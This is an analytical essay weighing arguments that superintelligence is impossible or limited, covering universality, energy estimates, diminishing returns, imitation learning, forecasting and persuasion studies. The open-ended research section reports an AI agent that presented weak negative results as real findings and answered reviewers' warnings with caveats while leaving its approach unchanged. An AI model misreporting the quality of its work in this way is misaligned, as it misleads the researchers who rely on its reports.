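The weak point is the fourth step. A fact might have a natural explanation that some minds can grasp but human minds can't. Deutsch tells Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. On his account, apes already have hardware that could understand quantum theory, but they lack the right program and can't acquire it by studying. He thinks humans do have a program that can explain everything, but universal hardware doesn't prove this. One reader in the forum discussion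 points out that if people were wrong about this, they could not easily discover it, because they couldn't think of the explanations they were missing.

Other readers object that computing something with a tool is different from understanding it. A person with a large enough notebook and unlimited time could work through a calculation without understanding the result.

Even if Deutsch is right, his conclusion is about what minds could eventually understand. It leaves open how fast they think, how much they can keep in mind and how often they make mistakes. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Small differences in accuracy also add up over many steps. Someone who makes an error in 1% of steps will get through a 100-step argument without a mistake 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With an error rate of 0.1%, the figure is 90%.

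Differences between people show that universality is a poor guide to performance. Patel mentioned a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, such people differ from physicists in their "software", meaning their knowledge, culture and interests. If two people can have the same potential and perform so differently, a machine with the same potential as people could outperform all of them.

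Deutsch answers the point about speed by arguing that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that they could expand their minds so easily. Reading a fast machine's conclusions would not be enough, because the reader would still think at her usual pace. She would need to do most of her thinking in the added hardware. Deutsch also starts by supposing that someone has built a machine that thinks faster than people, so his answer can't be a reason to think nobody will.

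### Brains and chips

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) reports that a human brain runs on about 12 watts, while Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, uses 21 million watts. Brains and computers differ as much in speed and size.

| | Human brain | Large computer |
|---|---|---|
| Time between one signal and the next | about a thousandth of a second | less than a billionth of a second |
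| Speed of signals | up to about 120 metres a second | about 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Size | about 1.4 litres | a building |
| Power | 12 watts | 21 million watts |

A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. In that time, a signal in optical fibre travels 300 kilometres. A computer the size of a small country could therefore pass a message from one end to the other as quickly as a brain does.

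Human brains could not keep growing, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis and our ancestors had to find enough food to keep their brains running. Engineers can make a computer larger by adding processors and supplying more power. Better hardware doesn't guarantee better thinking, since a bad program gives wrong answers however fast the computer runs it. But *Rise of artificial general intelligence* notes that a machine running a program as good as a person would already be ahead in speed, memory and access to data.

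Kelly accepts that any universal computer could reproduce human thought with unlimited time and memory, but objects that real computers have limited amounts of both. He argues in The Technium that machines made of very different materials won't do the same thinking in the same time, so human-like thought at a useful speed requires something like human tissue. He adds that the closer that tissue comes to a real brain, the more sense it makes to have a baby instead, since that takes only nine months.

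But a difference in speed could also favour the machine. Developers can train a model once and run thousands of copies. A baby needs another twenty years or more of care and education, and nobody can copy what she has learned into the next baby. A superintelligence also doesn't have to think as people do, and Kelly himself says that thinking differently will be AI's chief asset.

### The energy estimate

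Stiefel and Coggan try to calculate the cost. Their formula for the power that a superintelligence would need is

P = B × f × G × s.

- B is the power of one brain, 12 watts.
- f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain to do the same work.
- G is the number of human brains the machine has to match.
- s is the factor by which it has to surpass them. They set s at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

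They derive f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in biological detail. A simulation of 10 million neurons used 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. Scaled up to the 100 billion neurons of a human brain, it would use 2.7 billion watts and still run about 30,000 times slower than real time. After correcting for speed, they put f at 2.7 × 10¹³.

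If the machine has to match all 8 billion people, the formula gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, several trillion times US generating capacity. If it has to match only one person, the formula gives 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times that capacity. The second figure is the relevant one because a superintelligence has to outperform the best individuals, not everyone on Earth working together.

Even that figure depends on assumptions that other numbers in the paper undermine. Dividing 2.7 billion watts by 12 and multiplying by the 28,800 seconds in eight hours gives an f of about 6.5 × 10¹², a quarter of the published value. Stiefel and Coggan also calculate that the full simulation would need 14.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. Frontier performs 1.685 × 10¹⁸ for its 21 million watts, so at its efficiency the simulation would use about 182 million watts instead of 2.7 billion, provided it could keep Frontier's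 processors fully busy. They allow as well that a program which left out the precise biological detail might be 1,000 times more efficient. Applying these changes one after another gives:

| Change | Power needed, in watts | Compared with US capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None (as published, for one brain) | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ | 810 times |
| f recalculated | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 190 times |
| Frontier's efficiency | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 13 times |
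| Biological detail left out | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3% |

The last figure, 16 billion watts, is still enormous, but a large country could supply it.

A more basic problem with f is that it measures how hard it is for a computer to imitate neurons. Computers would look far better if we measured how hard it is for a brain to imitate a computer. Someone who takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers uses about 120 joules, roughly ten trillion times as much as Frontier uses for one operation. That doesn't show that brains are bad at thinking, and for the same reason the difficulty of simulating neurons doesn't show that computers are.

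The estimate also fits poorly with the energy use of existing systems. It implies that a computer would need 7.8 × 10¹³ joules, or about 22 gigawatt-hours, to reproduce one second of human thought. *Exploring subthreshold processing for next-generation TinyAI* puts the electricity used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at over 50 gigawatt-hours. By this estimate, the energy used for GPT-4's entire training would reproduce only a little more than two seconds of one person's thinking, yet GPT-4 could write programs and answer exam questions in many subjects. Stiefel and Coggan don't count writing text as evidence of human-level intelligence. They presume that a machine as intelligent as a person must carry out equally complex computation, however well its program is designed, but they don't show how much of a neuron's chemistry contributes to intelligence.

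The preprint *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* called the energy requirement a "hard limit". The published paper is more cautious. It says that superintelligence is not impossible in principle, and that computers built from organic molecules might be efficient enough. The human brain runs on 12 watts.

Physics sets a minimum energy for computing, and today's computers use far more than that. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Frontier supercomputer uses about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, roughly four billion times as much. Even if each operation erased 10,000 bits, computers could still become several hundred thousand times more efficient before reaching the minimum.

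### Diminishing returns

A newer form of the energy objection concerns the trend. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026) says that AI already needs exponentially more energy for very small gains. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the general case for such slowing: Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against the prediction that AI systems will improve themselves until they are soon orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks so extraordinary a claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect growth to slow down:

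- **Good ideas become harder to find.** In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
- **Single obstacles can hold up everything else.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's work but not the rest, the program can never run more than ten times faster.
- **Resources and physical laws get in the way.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.
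- **Performance rises more slowly than computing power.** In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains.

Thorstad also warns against assuming that fast growth will last. A well-known 1960 model, fitted to past population growth, predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

These are good reasons to doubt an explosion, but none of them implies that progress stops at the human level. Suppose a system's score rises by 100 points each time its computing power grows tenfold. Each gain requires far more computing power than the last, but the score has no upper limit, and the pattern doesn't change when it passes the best human score. Chess programs' ratings rose in roughly this way and kept rising after the programs overtook the world champion.

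A bottleneck does limit how much a program can improve, but the level it can reach depends on where it started. A program that can become at most ten times faster will never exceed half of human speed if it starts at a twentieth of human speed. If it starts at human speed, it can become ten times as fast as people.

Diminishing returns could still end progress in practice. If each improvement costs twice as much as the one before, a budget a thousand times larger pays for only about ten more improvements, and the money might run out before machines reach the human level. To show that it will, one would have to estimate how many improvements remain and what they cost, which Thorstad doesn't attempt. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and he says his reasons don't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible. He also accepts that diminishing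 returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His argument is therefore stronger against a machine that surpasses people by as much as people surpass mice than against one that clearly outperforms the best humans.

Kelly describes another bottleneck when he criticizes "thinkism", his name for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody could discover how cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking, because the answer depends on experiments that take time. Waiting for experiments would slow a superintelligence, as it does human scientists, but a machine that chose better experiments and learned more from each one would still be ahead of them.

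### Learning from people

Language models learn mostly by predicting what people have written. A perfect imitator would write as well as people do and make the same mistakes, so such a model might seem unable to do better than its sources.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that, in one case, a model that imitates experts can't outperform the best of them. Suppose several experts answer questions, each expert is equally likely to answer any given question, and a model learns to give every answer exactly as often as they do. The model's average score is then the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

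But a model doesn't have to give answers in the same proportions as its sources. It can always choose the most common one, which amounts to letting the experts vote. If three experts answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one of the three experts. With eleven such experts, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

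Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each answer with the probability it has learned. Lower temperatures favour the most likely answers. At 0.5, the usual formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 66%, 24% and 11%. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer.

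Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small language models on online games between players rated below a certain level. The models received the moves as text but not the rules. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. This fits the explanation that weaker players know many good moves but blunder at different moments, so a vote removes the blunders.

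A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves and suggest that this left less for voting to correct. They stress that their experiment shows a model removing errors, but is not evidence that one can find solutions no human expert could devise.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two further ways for a model to surpass its sources. One is selection, which works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical questions correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. Each gets 60% on a test with equal numbers of both. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal text and the doctor 80% of the medical text, a model that simply imitates them gets

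0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78,

or 78% in both subjects. It beats each of them on the whole test, but not the lawyer on law. Selection makes a model broader than any one person without making it better than the specialists.

The other way is generalisation. If one source says who a person's mother is and another says where the mother was born, a model can combine them to answer a question that neither source could answer alone. Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas by giving simulated experts partial knowledge of a fictional world. In the test of voting, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts still answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the experts agreed on the right answer more often than on any particular wrong one.

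Voting fails when experts share a mistake. European doctors recommended bloodletting for centuries, and a model trained on their books would have repeated that advice even more consistently than they did. To correct an error that everyone makes, a system needs information from a source other than people's opinions.

An AI system can learn to do better than people by trying things and checking the results. In reinforcement learning, the reward can come from the rules of a game, a program's tests or a proof checker, none of which depends on how well people do the task. AlphaZero learned chess this way and, as Zhang and colleagues note, far surpassed earlier champion programs such as Stockfish. A model that starts from human writing can improve in a similar way. If it solves a hard problem in only 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.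 A checker can pick out the successful attempt, and training on it makes the model more likely to use that method again.

Training a model by rewarding success works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it never does, there is nothing to reward, and experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this training mostly strengthens approaches a model already has. Human writing may therefore restrict what a model discovers, even though it doesn't determine how well the model performs. AlphaZero avoided this restriction by learning chess without human games. Learning without human examples is easier in chess than in biology because a computer can play millions of games a day.

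A human-level ceiling is hardest to rule out where feedback is slow or missing. A treatment meant to prevent dementia may take decades to test. For a novel or a moral argument, human judgement may be the only check. People can often recognise better work than they can produce, so a system trained on their approval may surpass them to some extent, but the training won't reward improvements they can't recognise.

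## The argument that people are already near the limit on important tasks

Two players who make no mistakes at noughts and crosses always draw, so against a careful child even the most intelligent machine can do no better than that. Some writers think that much more important tasks also leave little room above the best people. As an argument against superintelligence, the idea runs:

1. A superintelligence must clearly outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
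2. On many important tasks, trained people with good tools already do almost as well as anything could.
3. Nothing can clearly outperform them at those tasks.
4. So nobody can build a superintelligence.

This argument requires evidence that people are near the limit on particular tasks, which may be true of some tasks and not others. It doesn't require a limit on intelligence in general.

### How chance limits a forecaster

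In forecasting, the limit comes from chance. Researchers often grade forecasts by the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster gives it a probability q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

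On the right-hand side, p(1 − p) depends only on the event, and (q − p)² depends on the forecaster's error. For an event with a true chance of 70%, p(1 − p) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no forecaster can expect a lower score. Someone who says 60% can expect 0.22, which is already close to the limit.

The limit can change, however, because the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster can find out. Suppose a new kind of poll could divide these 70% events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and the other with a 45% chance. A forecaster with the poll could expect a score of about 0.15.

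### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there are few real-world intellectual tasks on which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

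*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up published later that year, explains the reasons for this view. It argues that chess rewards enormous amounts of calculation but forecasting needs only fairly simple calculation, so a well-trained team with modest software can get nearly all the accuracy that the data allow. It also argues that people's abilities come from mastering tools, including AI, and are not fixed by biology, so better AI can improve human performance as well as AI performance.

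The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected our ancestors for good Brier scores, so there is no reason to think people have reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never claimed a biological maximum. They also clarified that the irreducible error in forecasting is not fixed, since better polling, for example, reduces it.

Their argument allows people to use tools, which makes the comparison easier for people to win. A team that can consult the AI it is competing against can copy the AI's forecasts and at least tie. That may matter a great deal for how people and AI will work together, but superintelligence is defined by comparison with the best humans working without its help. The prediction itself mentions only "simple automated tools", which makes it a fairer test.

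### Chess, draughts and Go

People are poor judges of how close they are to perfect play. In the 1920s the world chess champion José Raúl Capablanca feared that the best players would soon draw nearly every game, and he proposed a larger board to prevent this. Computer analysis later showed that those players had been far from perfect.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Alexander writes in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that a top player at first needed a head start of one pawn to compete with the best program, and now needs about 2.4 pawns. The programs have improved more slowly in recent years but have not clearly stopped improving. Most experts believe that perfect chess ends in a draw, so Capablanca may have been right that there is a limit. But the best human play was at least 2.4 pawns short of it.

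DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in 2016. The following year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version by 100 games to none. Go programs can still lose to opponents who exploit their weaknesses, but in ordinary play they are far better than humans.

In draughts, unlike in chess and Go, the best human player was near the limit. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten serious games in 45 years, and in 2007 the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that perfect play leads to a draw. So the gap between the best people and perfect play varies widely even among board games, and nobody could have measured it in chess or Go by looking only at human players.

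Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is far better than people at chess, so these results don't refute their prediction. But the results do show that it would be unwise to infer a limit just because experts have stopped improving.

### AI against expert forecasters

AI systems are quickly catching up with expert forecasters. In 2025 *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that the best language models still did worse than the experts. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus launched FutureEval, which compares AI with the public and with a selected group it calls Pro Forecasters. Metaculus (2026) said the Pro Forecasters were still ahead, but that AI could pass them by mid-2027 on current trends.

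In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the two were statistically indistinguishable, so luck could account for the difference in their scores.

On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as how much Brent crude oil would cost and whether any US state or EU country would restrict building data centres. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours, using about $2,000 of computing power and data.

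The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about the next four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* calls such tournaments "exhibition results", although its author works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by people it certifies as Superforecasters, also points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that Metaculus's Pro Forecasters have not passed its certification. It says that AI companies have not taken up its invitation to a proper contest. *Not So Fast*, also from Good Judgment, says that forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model had seen. A system could get a good score by copying those prices without being able to forecast anything. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but its concern about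 copying is reasonable, and researchers could test it by hiding the prices.

AI may also be weaker at questions that matter more to decision-makers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Alexander's blog, describes tests from about a year earlier in which AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

AI now seems to match strong human forecasters on short-range questions. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform people at forecasting. Continued improvement well past the human level would count against their prediction.

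### How much room forecasting leaves

Daniel Reeves expects AI to become only slightly better at forecasting than the best people. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he argues that most of what people want to predict is chaotic, like next month's weather. He also co-authored a 2010 study of prediction markets for American football, baseball and film takings. The markets' errors were only about 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sport and 6% smaller for films.

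Alexander replies that sport is a bad guide because leagues deliberately make games hard to predict, for example by using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Someone who gives every event a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.25. The sports markets improved on this by 0.04, and Metaculus's Pro Forecasters by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions.

This shows that the result for sport does not set the limit for geopolitics, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement is left. The Pro Forecasters' score works out at about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that is due to chance and how much to error.

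Past progress in forecasting gives some reason to expect more. In a 2015 study, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If researchers had taken the ordinary forecasters' performance as the limit, they would have badly underestimated how far ahead people can forecast.

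Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%. He also makes three estimates, which he admits are very rough, of how well the best possible AI could do, based on the size of past improvements in forecasting and chess. For events that a market puts at 50% and that do go on to happen, such an AI would assign an average probability of 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the estimate.

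Reeves thinks that even if he is right about forecasting, forecasting is a poor test of AI in general. He compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game that depends entirely on luck. A machine's failure to beat people at Candy Land would be no evidence that it couldn't beat them at other tasks. Reeves expects AI to eventually become far better than people at most tasks.

### Small gains over many decisions

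Moving from 50% to 54% sounds unimpressive, but the value of a small advantage depends on how often someone can use it. Suppose a market prices an event at 50% when its true chance is 54%. An even-money bet of £1 makes an average profit of

0.54 − 0.46 = £0.08,

and it loses 46% of the time. After 1,000 independent bets of this kind, the average profit is £80, and the chance of an overall loss is less than 1%. If the bettor instead stakes 8% of her money each time, and her bets don't move the price, a typical run of 1,000 bets multiplies her money by about 25.

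Some AI forecasters have reported profits in real markets. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch had made 6% since June on $100,000 in the prediction market Kalshi, and that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The developer's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with enough traders some will be extraordinarily lucky.

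An insurer, a hospital or a trading firm makes thousands of similar decisions, so a system that was only slightly better at each one could end up far ahead. A machine could therefore be close to the best people on every forecast and still clearly outperform them over a year. A small advantage is worth much less when decisions are rare or when a single mistake is ruinous. A government that decides once whether to go to war cannot rely on its good and bad guesses averaging out.

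### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

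The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people and 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders also included 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
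|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their earlier conversations. They improved slightly, but this could have been chance. None of the researchers' estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

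The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were true.

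The tie could mean that the best debaters are near the limit of what a short message can achieve. Still, being able to write more in the same time is a real advantage, and there is no reason to exclude it from a definition based on what a system can do. The result also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons, because it shows that speed can be decisive outside games like chess.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave an average of 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

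Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues found that after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. This is a little too strong for persuasion, because Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than humans at getting people to act against their own interests, and giving away a few pence is at most a mild case of that. The experiments also used only text and involved strangers, so they don't show that AI would beat a trusted friend or a good salesperson face to face. They do show that highly trained people, with strong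 incentives and time to prepare, were well below the maximum for persuasion by text.

### Open-ended research

AI has done worse at research where nobody can check the answer automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan (2026), gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments on each question. The original authors then reviewed its papers as they would any conference submission.

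The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Within ten hours it had abandoned its most ambitious aims on both projects, and it left more than half of its budget for using the model unspent. AI reviewers had warned it about many of the same faults, but it mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the results were similar.

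There were only two papers, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the papers unambiguously poor. The findings are useful to weigh against AI's success with some open mathematical problems, where a computer can check a proof.

Results in which AI agents do worse than people at research are evidence about what AI could do in mid-2026, not about a human limit. If people were near the limit, a better system could outperform them only slightly, but results from agents that do worse than people give no information about how large that margin could be.

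The quality of research is also hard to measure. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers and found that about half of those accepted would have been rejected in a rerun. With a measure this noisy, a machine could be better than the best researchers for some time without anyone noticing, and an apparent limit on research quality may only reflect the limits of peer review.

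### Tasks limited by experiments and physical law

Other tasks have limits that no amount of thinking can remove. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that even unlimited cognitive ability would not bring unlimited skill at some tasks, such as predicting the behaviour of a human brain. Chaos makes weather forecasts no better than chance after about 15 days.

Physical law also limits some designs. A wind turbine can capture at most 59.3% of the energy in the wind that passes through it, and good turbines already capture 40 to 50%, so no human or AI could build one that captures twice as much.

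Experiments take time however clever the researcher is, as Kelly pointed out, but a better researcher might need fewer of them. If one candidate drug in ten works, a team that tests them one at a time needs ten trials on average to find one. If the team chooses candidates well enough that one in five works, it needs only five trials, which halves the search time even though each trial takes as long as before.

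### What a patchwork of limits would mean

The evidence suggests that people are near the limit of possible performance on some tasks and far from it on others. If they were near the limit on a large share of tasks, no system could clearly outperform them on those tasks, so none could meet the definition of superintelligence.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, and the best people are at the limit on 30 of them. A machine that ties with them on those 30 and clearly beats them on the other 70 fails the definition, since 70% is not "nearly all". But it is at least as good as the best human at every task, and better than any individual person, because nobody is the best at all 100. The argument would rule out superintelligence only in a technical sense, and almost everything people hope for or fear from such a machine would still be possible.

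Whether people have reached the limit on a task also depends on how one measures performance. A program that ties with the world champion at draughts can play thousands of games at once. If speed and cost count, people have reached the limit on fewer tasks.

To support a stronger conclusion, a critic would have to show that people are near the limit on most important tasks, including science, engineering, strategy and law. The two examples of forecasting and persuasion would not establish that, even if both held up. The prediction about forecasting is still unresolved, and highly trained people have turned out to be well short of the limit in persuasion by text.
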